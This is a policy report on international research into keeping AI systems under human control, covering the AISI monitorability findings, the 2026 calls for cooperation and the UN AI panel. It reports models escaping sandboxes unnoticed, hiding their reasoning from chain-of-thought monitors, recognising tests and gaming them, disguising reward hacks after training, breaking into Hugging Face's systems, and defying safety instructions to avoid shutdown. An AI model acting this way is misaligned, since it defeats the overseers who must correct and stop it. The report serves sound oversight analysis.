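# International research on AI control: the proposals, the existing bodies and what a joint programme would need

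## What research on AI control covers, and why countries might share it

AI control is the work of keeping artificial intelligence systems under human direction, so that people can oversee, correct and shut them down. Most research on it concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. A handful of companies build these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The models increasingly work as agents, which means that a user sets a goal and the system plans and carries out a long series of steps on a computer with little supervision. In 2026, scientists, government officials and some of the companies' employees called on countries to do this research together. Whether they should depends a good deal on what the research is and whether anyone would do enough of it otherwise.

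### Control and alignment

Alignment, which people often confuse with control, means making a system's aims and behaviour match what its developers and users intend. A bank manager tries to hire honest cashiers, which is like alignment, but still counts the tills every evening, which is like control. Control would matter much less if anyone could confirm that a model was aligned, but nobody can at present. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) observes that scientists do not even know what coherent goals, if any, today's models have. In practice, alignment research therefore deals with behaviour.

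In Singapore, more than 100 participants from 11 countries discussed a draft by Song and colleagues, who use "control" more narrowly, to mean monitoring a system once it exists and stepping in where necessary. Some researchers narrow it further, to safeguards that should hold even if a model has bad aims. The broad sense suits a discussion of what governments might do together, because governments care about preventing loss of control, whichever method achieves that. Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. It could happen passively, as people cede control to AI systems, or because a system actively works against the measures that restrain it.

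### The lines of research

Much of the field consists of evaluation, meaning structured tests of what a model can do and how it tends to behave. Developers need to know both, because a model might be able to break into a company's network yet never do so unprompted. A failed attempt to draw out a dangerous ability proves little, since a better tester might have succeeded, and Song and colleagues judge that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability. The science of measuring these things is still young. A high score may reflect skill at taking tests, results may not carry over to real use, and a quality like deceptiveness is hard to quantify.

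Evaluators mostly study how a model behaves, without looking inside it. Interpretability researchers try to work out from the numbers inside the model why it behaves as it does. If they succeeded, a developer could check a model without relying on its behaviour in tests, which would greatly help with models that behave differently when tested.

Control research also covers how to oversee a system that is better at its job than its overseer. *Loss of Oversight*, a May 2026 report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, divides oversight into auditing a model before release, monitoring it in use and investigating after something goes wrong. People cannot read everything that large numbers of AI agents do, so developers commonly use one AI model to monitor another. The monitor reads the agent's actions and often its chain of thought,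 the text in which a model works through a problem before it acts. The monitor can block a step or call in a person.

One proposal for overseeing models well beyond human ability is a chain in which people oversee a modest system, that system oversees a stronger one, and so on. Song and colleagues point to a group at MIT that wants to estimate how likely such schemes are to succeed. Such estimates matter because a chain can be much less reliable than its individual links. If each of three links holds 90% of the time, and they fail independently, the whole chain holds only about 73% of the time.

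Other researchers try to train models to behave reliably in the first place. Training rewards a model for results that score well, but the score never quite matches what the developer wanted. Song and colleagues describe a system that wrote "let's hack" while doing programming tasks and found solutions that passed the tests without solving the problems. When the developer trained it to avoid such plans, it learned to disguise them. Training a model to stop showing signs of a problem therefore risks making it look better without making it safer.

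Developers have to decide from all this evidence whether to use a model. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use, and it is only as good as the evaluations and monitors it relies on. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated August, comes close to one. Its section on misalignment (aims or behaviour that depart from what the developer intended) rests on eight numbered claims. These include that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that undetected severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from milder misalignment. The company also lists ways it could be wrong. For example, models may recognise tests more often than it believes, or their abilities may change suddenly as they grow.

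### How far the problem is from solved

AISI tests frontier models before release. In December 2026, its researchers reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that let a monitor catch misbehaviour are weakening, and wrote that "Alignment is not solved." In the underlying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add that some of the decline came faster than they had anticipated.

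*AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives the main figures from AISI's tests. Without writing out any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for the models AISI had tested earlier was about six minutes. A monitor that reads the chain of thought cannot check reasoning that a model does not write out. AISI also told models to try to escape from a simulated sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the attempts it made, compared with under 15% for earlier models.

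The 45% excludes runs in which the model refused to try, which made up 64% of its runs. If it refused as often in the weakest sandbox as elsewhere, it escaped that sandbox unnoticed in about one run in six. AISI was also testing a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. Monitors caught nearly all the escapes that took the most complicated actions, and AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially where misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning. But its researchers see no sign that the trend will reverse by itself. 凤凰网 reported that in one pre-release test, the same Claude model considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, which makes good behaviour in tests harder to interpret.

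METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, supplied the other finding. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, misalignment in its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess, but they attributed the low risk mainly to what the models could not yet do and less to safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly light and drew only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review but removed nothing.

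The reason they gave matters more than the verdict, because if a model is safe because it is not very capable, that reason will stop holding at some point as the model improves. Two weeks later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

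### Four jobs for an international body

Governments that want to help could set up several quite different things. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, listed eight functions that international bodies might perform, from building consensus on risks to controlling the supply of chips. Where research on control is concerned, these come down to four jobs:

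- Assess research: review what exists and tell governments what it amounts to, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does.
- Fund or coordinate research that other people carry out.
- Carry out research, with the body's own staff and machines. Ho and colleagues cite the particle physics laboratory CERN as a precedent.
- Set rules, and perhaps enforce them. The usual example is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check nuclear sites.

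Ho and colleagues treat supporting research and conducting it as a single function, but the two differ greatly in practice. A grant-maker needs money and good judges of research, while a laboratory needs compute (the specialised chips that train and run models), access to the companies' models and protection against theft. Ho and colleagues warned that a joint safety project could struggle to get access to models, and that it might not be worth drawing safety researchers away from frontier companies.

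The jobs also depend on one another. An assessment body can only summarise existing research. The IPCC assessment that Ho and colleagues cite drew on 14,000 scientific papers, and they saw a relative lack of research on the risks of advanced AI. Rule-makers face the same gap. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, argues that it is premature to talk of "verifying" companies' safety commitments, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether more powerful systems might try to undermine human control, and the companies' claims are too imprecise to confirm or refute. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the field first needs far more concrete evidence. An inspectorate set up now would have the right to enter a company's buildings, but its inspectors would not have an agreed idea of what to measure.

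### The public-good argument

Suppose a new method for overseeing agents costs 100 to develop and, once published, is worth 30 to each of five countries. A country that paid for it alone would lose 70, so none would do so. If the five split the cost equally, each would pay 20 for a benefit of 30, leaving a total surplus of 50. Economists call such a method a public good because every country can benefit from it whether or not it paid, so each has a reason to leave the cost to others.

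Even with an agreement, each country is tempted to leave and let the others pay. If one country drops out and the other four carry on, they pay 25 each and still come out 5 ahead, while the dropout gets the full benefit of 30 for nothing. If a second country leaves, the remaining three would each pay about 33 for a benefit of 30, so they would do better to stop. Four is therefore the smallest group that can sustain the project on equal shares. In a group of four, nobody gains by leaving, because the project would stop and the country that left would lose the method too. A programme of this kind can therefore carry one free rider, and the countries will disagree over which of them it should be.

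The result depends on the numbers. A country that valued the method at 120 would pay for it alone, and the other four would benefit without paying. If the method were worth only 15 to each country, the five together would gain 75, which is less than the method would cost, so they would be right not to fund it.

### Companies and rivals

The sum leaves out the companies, which have commercial reasons to make models controllable, since customers don't want agents that delete their files. If a method is worth more than 100 to a single company, that company will probably develop it without government help. OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some of their training in 2026 to improve safety after a run of incidents, as Cotra notes, so companies do accept some delay for safety unprompted.

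A company loses customers when its models misbehave often and visibly, but it has much less reason to spend money on preventing a rare disaster that would mostly harm people who never bought anything from it. *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) argues that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety, because falling behind is too damaging. This is one insider's account, written when he was about to join METR, and it does not measure the shortfall, though it does fit the incentives.

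Companies that do fund this research may duplicate each other's work. Cotra reports that competitors find it very hard, socially and legally, to share detailed safety information in private. They learn about each other's work mainly from publications, which generally lack the practical detail that would make them most useful. If five companies each spend 100 developing the same method, sharing the first result would have saved 400. Avoiding this waste would be a reason to cooperate even if companies neglected no part of the research.

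Rivalry is the more awkward problem. A method that makes a model follow instructions reliably also makes it a better product, so whoever publishes it may help a competitor to build faster. If two of the five countries in the example are rivals, and each thinks the other's use of the method sets it back by 25, the method is worth only 5 to each of them. The total value then falls from 150 to 100, which equals the cost and leaves no surplus.

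Companies already make this kind of calculation. Anthropic cut from the November assessment most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That evidence concerned the speed of AI research, and companies might be more willing to share methods of control. But a method becomes a public good only when someone publishes it.

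Countries also have a reason to share control research. Accidents and misuse cross borders, so a state's own regulation may fail to protect it even at home, as Ho and colleagues point out. On this view, part of what a country gains from a control method comes from its rivals using the method too, and a country that withholds the method gives up that part. Song and colleagues compare this to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for orders but collaborate on safety information. Sharing can make a rival both safer and faster, and the balance between the two depends on the research. Agreed risk thresholds look fairly easy to share, while techniques for drawing out a model's dangerous abilities look much harder.

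## The calls of 2026 and what they ask for

Between late July and early November 2026, AI company staff, heads of government, company chiefs and scientists called for countries to act together on advanced AI. Journalists mostly reported these as calls for oversight or regulation, but the signatories asked for a wider range of things.

Two campaigns in 2025 led up to the calls of 2026. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on absolute prohibitions for AI, with strong enforcement. It gave the example of a ban on letting AI systems decide to launch nuclear weapons, but its organisers, including the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), left the choice of prohibitions to later negotiation. More than 300 prominent people signed it. The deadline is now weeks away, and none of the 2026 texts contains a red line.

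The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a think tank that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, went further by calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. More than 50,000 people signed its statement, according to the AI Safety Newsletter. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be developed safely and controllably and the public strongly supported developing it. Scientists could hardly reach such agreement without a great deal of research on control, but the statement, like most of the appeals of 2026, includes no request for anyone to fund or carry out that research.

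### The letter from company staff

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for others to use. Soon afterwards, on 28 July, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies published a short statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted the full text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

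The signatories say the leading companies think they may be close to automating AI research. They warn that AI could then advance faster than anyone can understand or control it, and that society might need to buy time. But they say no company or country wants to slow down alone, and nobody has the means to slow everyone down together. They therefore ask the US government to back an international effort to develop those means, which they call "technical and governance tools". They do not ask anyone to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said they did not want a pause (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

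The call had 1,134 signatories at launch, 267 of them anonymous, according to akrolsmir (2026), who saved a copy of the list as *Pacing the Frontier*. Mowshowitz reported 1,224 a day later, and the blogger Simon Willison later recorded 1,324. Mowshowitz quotes a tally, based on LinkedIn headcounts, that puts the signatories at only about 10% of Anthropic's employees, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. But they included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

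Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that his company had helped to shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The letter therefore comes close to official policy for those two companies. It looks more like a request from companies that want someone to hold their competitors to the same pace than a protest by worried staff. They may well be sincere, because a company that fears both the consequences of going fast and losing by going slowly has good reason to want a common rule.

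The signatories did not specify the tools. By Nolan's account, the companies want neutral, government-backed guidance for verifying a slowdown and holding everyone to the same rules at the same time. If so, the technical tools would largely be ways to check from outside whether a company or country has slowed down. Inventing these takes new research, so the request falls partly under funding or coordinating research. But that research is about what developers are doing, and a government could have a perfect method for checking that without knowing how to keep a capable model under control.

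Slowing down would at least give control researchers more time, though how much that helps depends on what they can do with it. A commenter quoted by Mowshowitz used to think a slowdown was pointless, but changed his mind after seeing how much AI agents speed up the best alignment researchers. He now thinks six extra months might decide how things turn out. The agents also speed up work on more capable models, but an agreed slowdown would hold back only that work.

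The people who signed differ over what to do first. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI would start with more openness inside the US about training and internal use of models, because voters and lawmakers need that information to decide on the pace of development. His colleague Dean Ball thinks the US and China would be enough to begin with. Both would start with fewer countries than the phrase "international effort" might suggest.

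Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has warned for years that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity, went through the letter clause by clause and found it too weak. He objected in particular to what the signatories want time for. In his view, security measures are futile against machines that can improve their own intelligence, and oversight doesn't solve the problem either. If he is right, most research on monitoring and containment is irrelevant, and the only useful tools are those that stop development. AISI's finding that monitoring gets harder as models improve gives his view some support, but it is far from showing that no safeguard could work. Much control research aims to find out which safeguards might.

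The companies' staff had asked the government to act, but in early September the lawmakers behind three US state laws on frontier AI called on the companies themselves to agree a common framework for pacing. The New York State Assembly (2026) published their statement. However, an agreement among competitors to slow down could easily conflict with competition law. Geoff Penington of OpenAI raised this problem when he signed the July letter, and it is one reason why the companies want a government involved.

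### Heads of government and company chiefs at the UN

Norway and Finland led the next appeal, which they published on 21 September, the week world leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly. The launch list on the Finnish president's website, headed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), has 22 names, including Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission. The other 21 come from 20 countries, since both the president and the prime minister of Finland signed. The leaders left the text open for others to join, and later counts differ. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries a day later and noted that the US, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were missing. American and Chinese companies build nearly all of the most capable models, so the leaders were mostly making requests of companies outside their jurisdiction.

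The leaders addressed three groups. They asked companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and evaluation by independent experts with enough access to judge the risks. Making testing mandatory requires a law, which the leaders did not promise to pass.

The leaders call on governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation. This is the closest they come to addressing research, and they are concerned with who can use it. Kenya and Moldova, which both signed, have no frontier developers of their own and would otherwise have to take a foreign company's word that its model is safe. Training their experts would help them check such claims, but it would not produce better tests.

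The final recommendation asks only that UN member states explore creating an institution that can set standards, "enable verification" and convene states when models cross certain capability thresholds. Enabling verification could mean sending inspectors, or just maintaining rules that states use to check one another. The thresholds would be of little use without better tests, because a model could cross one well before anyone knew to convene the states.

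Anthony Aguirre, who runs FLI, welcomed the leaders' concern but wanted binding rules at once. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement: World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, demanded that every country do the following:

- license AI companies only if they guarantee, before development and again before release, that their systems are safe and controllable;
- make companies liable for serious harm, and their executives criminally liable;
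- halt work on the most dangerous capabilities, especially AI that improves itself;
- shut companies that fail basic safety requirements out of the market.

Most of this does not depend on Washington or Beijing. Any country can close its own market, and companies would take the threat seriously if the EU made it. But nobody can yet confirm that a frontier model is aligned, so an honest company could not give the guarantee. A regulator would have to either refuse every licence, which would amount to a ban, or accept assurances it could not check. Liability avoids this problem because courts can examine harm that has already happened, but it works badly for a disaster too big for any company to pay for. Binding rules may well have to come before control research for political reasons, but they would still need its results to be more than a ban or a formality.

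On 23 September, Altman and Amodei briefed the UN Security Council together with Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face. The Council heard from both the company whose models had broken in and the company they had broken into. Aguirre reports that the three called for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents. These requests also concern rules. Companies give up little by making them, since one common test is cheaper than a different one in each country. The Security Council can bind states, but the US has a veto there, and the day before the briefing President Trump had rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

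### The scientists' letter

Three weeks later, scientists made the most specific of the five appeals. *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026) appeared on 13 October with 420 signatories, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI. Many of the others work on computer security. David Lie of the University of Toronto, a signatory, told BetaKit that the scientists drafted the letter after talking to people in both the AI and security communities (*Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, 2026).

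The two communities tend to read the summer's incidents differently. To an alignment researcher, they show that models do things their developers did not intend. To a security engineer, they show that somebody built a poor sandbox. The scientists accept both readings, and state plainly that the world needs more AI safety research as well as better containment. They then make three recommendations:

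- Organisations that develop or test models capable of cyberattacks should adopt strong containment immediately, and at first keep such models off the internet altogether.
- An international body should standardise good practice for models that do need outside connections, covering both alignment and containment. It should also keep a record of containment failures.
- Organisations must report such failures to the body, which would eventually make them public.

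The second recommendation deals with the harder case of agents in use. A company can disconnect a model while testing it, but customers want agents that can send emails and buy train tickets. The developer has to decide which actions to permit, and the scientists point out that people can predict only to a limited extent what a model will do. They describe getting this balance right as a significant challenge for the two fields to work on together. This is an important research question, but they ask the new body to standardise best practices, which works only if good enough practices exist.

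The register of failures would do more for research. Each company knows mostly about its own incidents. Researchers who want to know whether breakouts share a cause have to rely on what the companies choose to publish, and a company that publishes freely looks worse than a rival that keeps quiet. Compulsory reporting would remove that disadvantage. It would need national laws, because an international body cannot by itself make a company in California report anything.

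News coverage made the proposal sound stronger than it is. BetaKit's headline refers to an "international AI regulator", and the Reuters (2026) headline is *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards*. The scientists' three recommendations include a duty to report, but no power to enforce standards or to license or block a model. According to BetaKit, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, has suggested something closer to a regulator, a "technology stability board" that would regulate testing, evaluation and release and receive incident reports.

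Henna Virkkunen, the European Commissioner in charge of technology, told Reuters a few days before the letter appeared that the EU's AI Act was enough to deal with the risks from rogue AI systems. Less than three weeks earlier, the Commission's president had signed the call to explore a new international institution.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign either. He has argued that the recent incidents mainly reflect engineering failures rather than existential risks from AI, Reuters reported. The scientists partly agree, since their first recommendation is pure engineering, but they disagree with him about what problems would remain once the sandboxes are good. If LeCun is right, companies can fix the problem with security techniques they already have, and an international programme on control has little to add. But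 when a model breaks out of a weak sandbox, the incident shows that the model tried to get out as well as that the sandbox was weak. Developers can build a stronger sandbox, but to predict what a model will attempt once it has a customer's passwords and an internet connection, they need to understand the model better.

### The Paris declaration

President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted the last of the five on 9 November, at a meeting that about 50 people attended in person or by video. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) are the same text under two names. The Dutch page lists nine countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It also lists nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral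 AI. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, leaves out Japan, Sierra Leone and the UK but adds a tenth company, Sakana AI. The Dutch list is the better guide because it comes from a government that signed.

Fewer countries signed in Paris than in September, but France, Japan and the UK, which had not signed in September, now did. More importantly, companies that build frontier models signed commitments of their own. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the meeting, but the US, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

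The signatories commit to building a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, including loss of control. They accept that everyone who makes or deploys AI bears responsibility for it, and the developers among them promise to disclose known risks and to be able to shut down their models, even during training. The signatories also commit to sharing information about serious incidents and early warning signs.

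Much of the first commitment is research, though it is not labelled as such. The signatories want evaluation tools and methods that keep pace with the models. Because the models are improving quickly, someone will have to keep inventing new tools and methods. The signatories also plan to publish their non-sensitive findings in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could hold test protocols and results. Contributions may be slow because the repository would be a public good. The signatories did not say who will fund it, who will run it or when it will open, though they give a supporting role to the existing international network of government AI institutes.

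CeSIA complained that the text is too weak, according to Stanciuc, who also noted the absence of shared risk limits. CeSIA helped to organise the 2025 call for red lines, so its criticism could be expected, but the wording supports it. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing arrangements, so a company that already admits evaluators on its own terms need not change anything. On incidents, the signatories will explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help", which leaves them free to decide that it would not. They promise strict compliance only with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, so the promise requires nothing in a country without such standards.

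Still, the promise to be able to shut models down is more concrete than anything in the September call. An outside evaluator could test it by asking a company to halt a training run and timing how long that takes, but nobody has agreed to allow such a test.

### Where research comes in

The use of the word "research" in each call gives a rough idea of its priorities. The July letter uses it once, for the automated AI research that the signatories want to be able to slow down. The leaders' September call does not use it. The Paris declaration uses it three times, always next to "innovation", as something that safety measures should leave room for. Only the scientists in October use it to mean research on safety, and they do so twice.

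People can ask for research without using the word, so counting requests is fairer. The staff letter makes one request, and the leaders' call, the scientists' letter and the Paris declaration make three each. Two of these ten plainly require someone to create something that does not exist yet: the tools for pacing development, and the evaluation methods in the Paris declaration. The other eight mainly concern standards, testing, containment, incident reports, verification and who is responsible for what, as did the company chiefs' requests at the Security Council. None of the signatories proposes a budget, a laboratory or a supply of compute for control research.

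This may reflect the format of open letters more than what the signatories want. A short text attracts more names if it leaves out funding, and a government can endorse a standard without finding a budget for it. The incidents also drew attention to measures that could prevent another one soon, which research seldom does. No one needed to draw up a list of research questions either, because scientists had already done so in the Singapore Consensus.

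But the omission is a drawback, because a standards body without researchers to support it would have to go back to the best companies for new standards as models outgrew the existing ones.

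## The UN scientific panel on AI, compared with the climate bodies

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met in March 2026, and by late September it had published a report and a warning about loss of control. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said in February that the panel aimed to "make human control a technical reality", according to SpaceDaily's *UN panel aims for 'human control' of AI* (2026). That would take a research programme, but the General Assembly set up the panel as an assessment body. Governments have used both kinds of body in climate science for decades, so comparing the panel with them gives a fair idea of what the UN has left out.

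### How the panel works

The UN General Assembly created the panel by consensus in August 2025. Its *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) provide for 40 experts, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation. They must produce one report a year on existing research into the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, and may add shorter thematic briefs. They may not prescribe policy, and military AI is outside their remit. This rules out examining whether an army could stop an agent that picks targets, though the panel can examine whether a company could stop one that runs its servers.

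More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join in the autumn of 2025, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ*. Guterres recommended 40 of them, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, although the United States had not blocked the resolution creating the panel. The panel includes two Americans, two members from China and one from Russia. Its members elected Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as co-chairs. Guterres called the panel's adoption a "foundational step toward global scientific understanding of AI" (Euronews, 2026).

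The General Assembly gave the panel no new money and asked Guterres to support it from existing resources. It also encouraged governments, companies and foundations to contribute voluntarily and disclose what they gave. *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) lists the donors as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic fund of eBay's founder. The UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies coordinates the secretariat, with staff from two other UN agencies.

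The same resolution created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of up to two days at which the panel presents its report to governments, companies and civil society. The first took place in Geneva in July 2026. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) describes the Dialogue as a non-negotiating format, in which participants exchange views and do not draft treaties. The co-chairs of the 2027 meeting in New York will also consult governments on shared priorities.

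Those priorities will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement that led to both bodies. The General Assembly may also decide in that review whether to keep the bodies. The panel will then be working with a new Secretary-General, because Guterres is stepping down after a decade in office. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) says he is leaving at a critical moment for global AI governance.

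### What the panel has found about control

In its preliminary report of July 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) concluded that there are no reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI systems. Scientists cannot guarantee that an agent will follow its instructions, and there is growing evidence of agents that did not. In laboratory tests, some systems broke safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Models may also recognise that they are being tested and hide what they can do. The panel lists this among the failures that current oversight cannot reliably catch.

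Researchers had reported most of this before, but the panel adds more on who holds the evidence. Companies largely design the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mostly see only the results that companies choose to share. The public therefore depends on the developers' goodwill in a way it does not for medicines or aircraft. The panel gives an example from interpretability, where researchers can train a simple program, called a classifier, to estimate from a model's internal activity whether the model is being honest. Outsiders can try this on a closed model only if the company gives them access to that activity.

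The panel also doubts the common remedy of having a person approve what the system does, because adding a reviewer at the end of a process, or at every step, does not automatically improve the outcome. It wants people to concentrate on uncertain cases, ethical judgements and work that no machine can yet check. Nobody has made human oversight measurable, with clear expectations for when a person should intervene and which actions must be reversible. Many countries could use research into what those expectations should be, whether or not they build frontier models.

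The second publication came on 21 September, the day of the Norwegian and Finnish appeal. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, presented the panel's first thematic brief, on the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Bengio said researchers had long warned of three conditions that could together lead to loss of control: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. He said all three had now occurred together in a real system.

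If an escape needs all three conditions (goal, capability and environment), removing any one should prevent it. A better sandbox would have changed the environment, and the panel accepts that OpenAI's basic cybersecurity was at fault. But agents in use need outside connections, and developers keep making them more capable, so over time the goal is the condition left to work on. The panel is most troubled that today's training can give agents aims of their own, and that they may then deliberately ignore safety rules and hide the evidence.

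The panel does not predict a severe loss of control, nor does it treat the uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable. Its press office went further, announcing that the traditional model of safeguarding "is unravelling", and Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026) led with that claim. The incident exposed a serious failure at one company, but it is weak evidence about safeguards in general. AISI later found that monitoring still catches many escapes, which suggests that safeguards are weakening rather than collapsing.

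### Who writes and who approves

The UN panel is modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), but the two work very differently. The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme set up the IPCC in 1988. Its members are 195 governments, which agree on the outline of each report, nominate authors and comment on drafts. The authors are volunteers, and the 2021 volume on the physical science alone had 234 of them.

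Governments then approve the Summary for Policymakers line by line. The scientists are present and can reject wording that the underlying chapters do not support. This is slow, and a full cycle takes six to seven years, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Approval has also become harder as climate change has become more politicised. But a government that has agreed to every line can't easily dismiss the summary afterwards.

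Governments have no such control over the AI panel. Its 40 members wrote the July report themselves in about four months, and the UN does not review or approve their findings. Governments influence the panel mainly by appointing its members and deciding whether it continues. This lets the panel work faster and without negotiating its wording with governments, but it also means that no government has committed itself to anything in the report. The United States opposed the panel's appointment and has even less reason to feel bound by its findings.

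From the start, developing countries wanted governments to have some say in the panel's administration and more influence over who sat on it, while richer countries strongly opposed this. Tony Oweke, who wrote the Council on Foreign Relations article, had represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, so he is not a neutral source. He still makes a reasonable point that scientists who work in complete isolation from governments risk being irrelevant to them.

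The AI panel also started without rules for handling disagreement. The IPCC's member governments set its procedures, whereas the General Assembly could not agree on detailed principles and left them out. IPCC authors use probability words with fixed meanings, so "likely" means a chance of at least 66%. The AI panel reported a "broad consensus" and added only that members need not endorse every point. Tucker and colleagues criticise this because the panel's mandate includes documenting disagreements as well as agreement. A minister who reads that loss of control is a growing risk cannot tell whether 25 or 39 of the 40 members think so.

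### The research behind the climate reports

The IPCC depends heavily on the World Climate Research Programme (WCRP). The World Meteorological Organization and the International Council of Scientific Unions founded the WCRP in 1980, eight years before the IPCC. It identifies gaps in climate science and coordinates research to fill them, and national agencies pay for most of the work.

Its best-known project compares climate models. Dozens of groups around the world run the same experiments on their own models and publish the results in a common format. In one experiment, each group suddenly quadruples the carbon dioxide in its simulated atmosphere and records how far the temperature rises.

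The IPCC's 2021 assessment used the sixth round of this project. The models' estimates of the long-term warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide ranged from under 2°C to more than 5°C. The IPCC also considered evidence from past climates and from the warming so far, and judged that the true figure was likely to be between 2.5°C and 4°C. Because every group had run the same experiment, the IPCC could establish with confidence that some of the newest models overestimated warming.

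AI has nothing on this scale for research on control, though it has some shared measures of capabilities. The panel's July report charts the progress of frontier models using data from METR and the research group Epoch AI, which both compare models from many companies. Governments also need to know whether the safeguards around these models work, which the charts don't measure. The panel found no comparable standards for evaluation across countries. Joint tests by government AI institutes come closest to filling this gap.

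In an AI version of the climate comparisons, every developer might run its models in the same simulated sandboxes, under the same monitor, and publish how often the models escaped. AISI has already tried something like this on several companies' models. If every developer took part in every round, researchers could see which training methods or monitors were associated with fewer escapes, and whether a result held for models in general or only for one company's.

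A joint programme of AI tests would be harder to organise than the climate version. Public institutions own most climate models, while private companies produced 91% of the notable AI models of 2025, according to the panel. Climate scientists publish their experiments in full, but an AI model may have memorised the answers to a published test, so AI researchers increasingly keep tests private. Someone trusted by rival companies and countries would have to keep the joint programme's tests. AI models, unlike climate models, can also behave better when they recognise a test, so if one escaped less often than another, the reason might be that it was better at spotting the test.

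Money may be a smaller obstacle. The WCRP needs only a small secretariat because the participating countries pay for their own scientists and supercomputers. A UN body with almost no budget could in principle coordinate research in the same way. But the AI panel is only allowed to analyse existing research, so governments would have to widen its mandate or give the job to another body.

None of the UN's current plans does that. Camelli and de Mooij suggest that governments use the first two Global Dialogues to agree a common framework for evaluating frontier models. Regulators and the panel would develop the framework together. It could settle what to test and what companies must disclose, but somebody would still have to invent the tests. The institution that Norway, Finland and others want the UN to explore would also deal mainly with standards and verification. Climate science had a research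 programme before it had an assessment body, whereas the UN has begun its work on AI with assessment.
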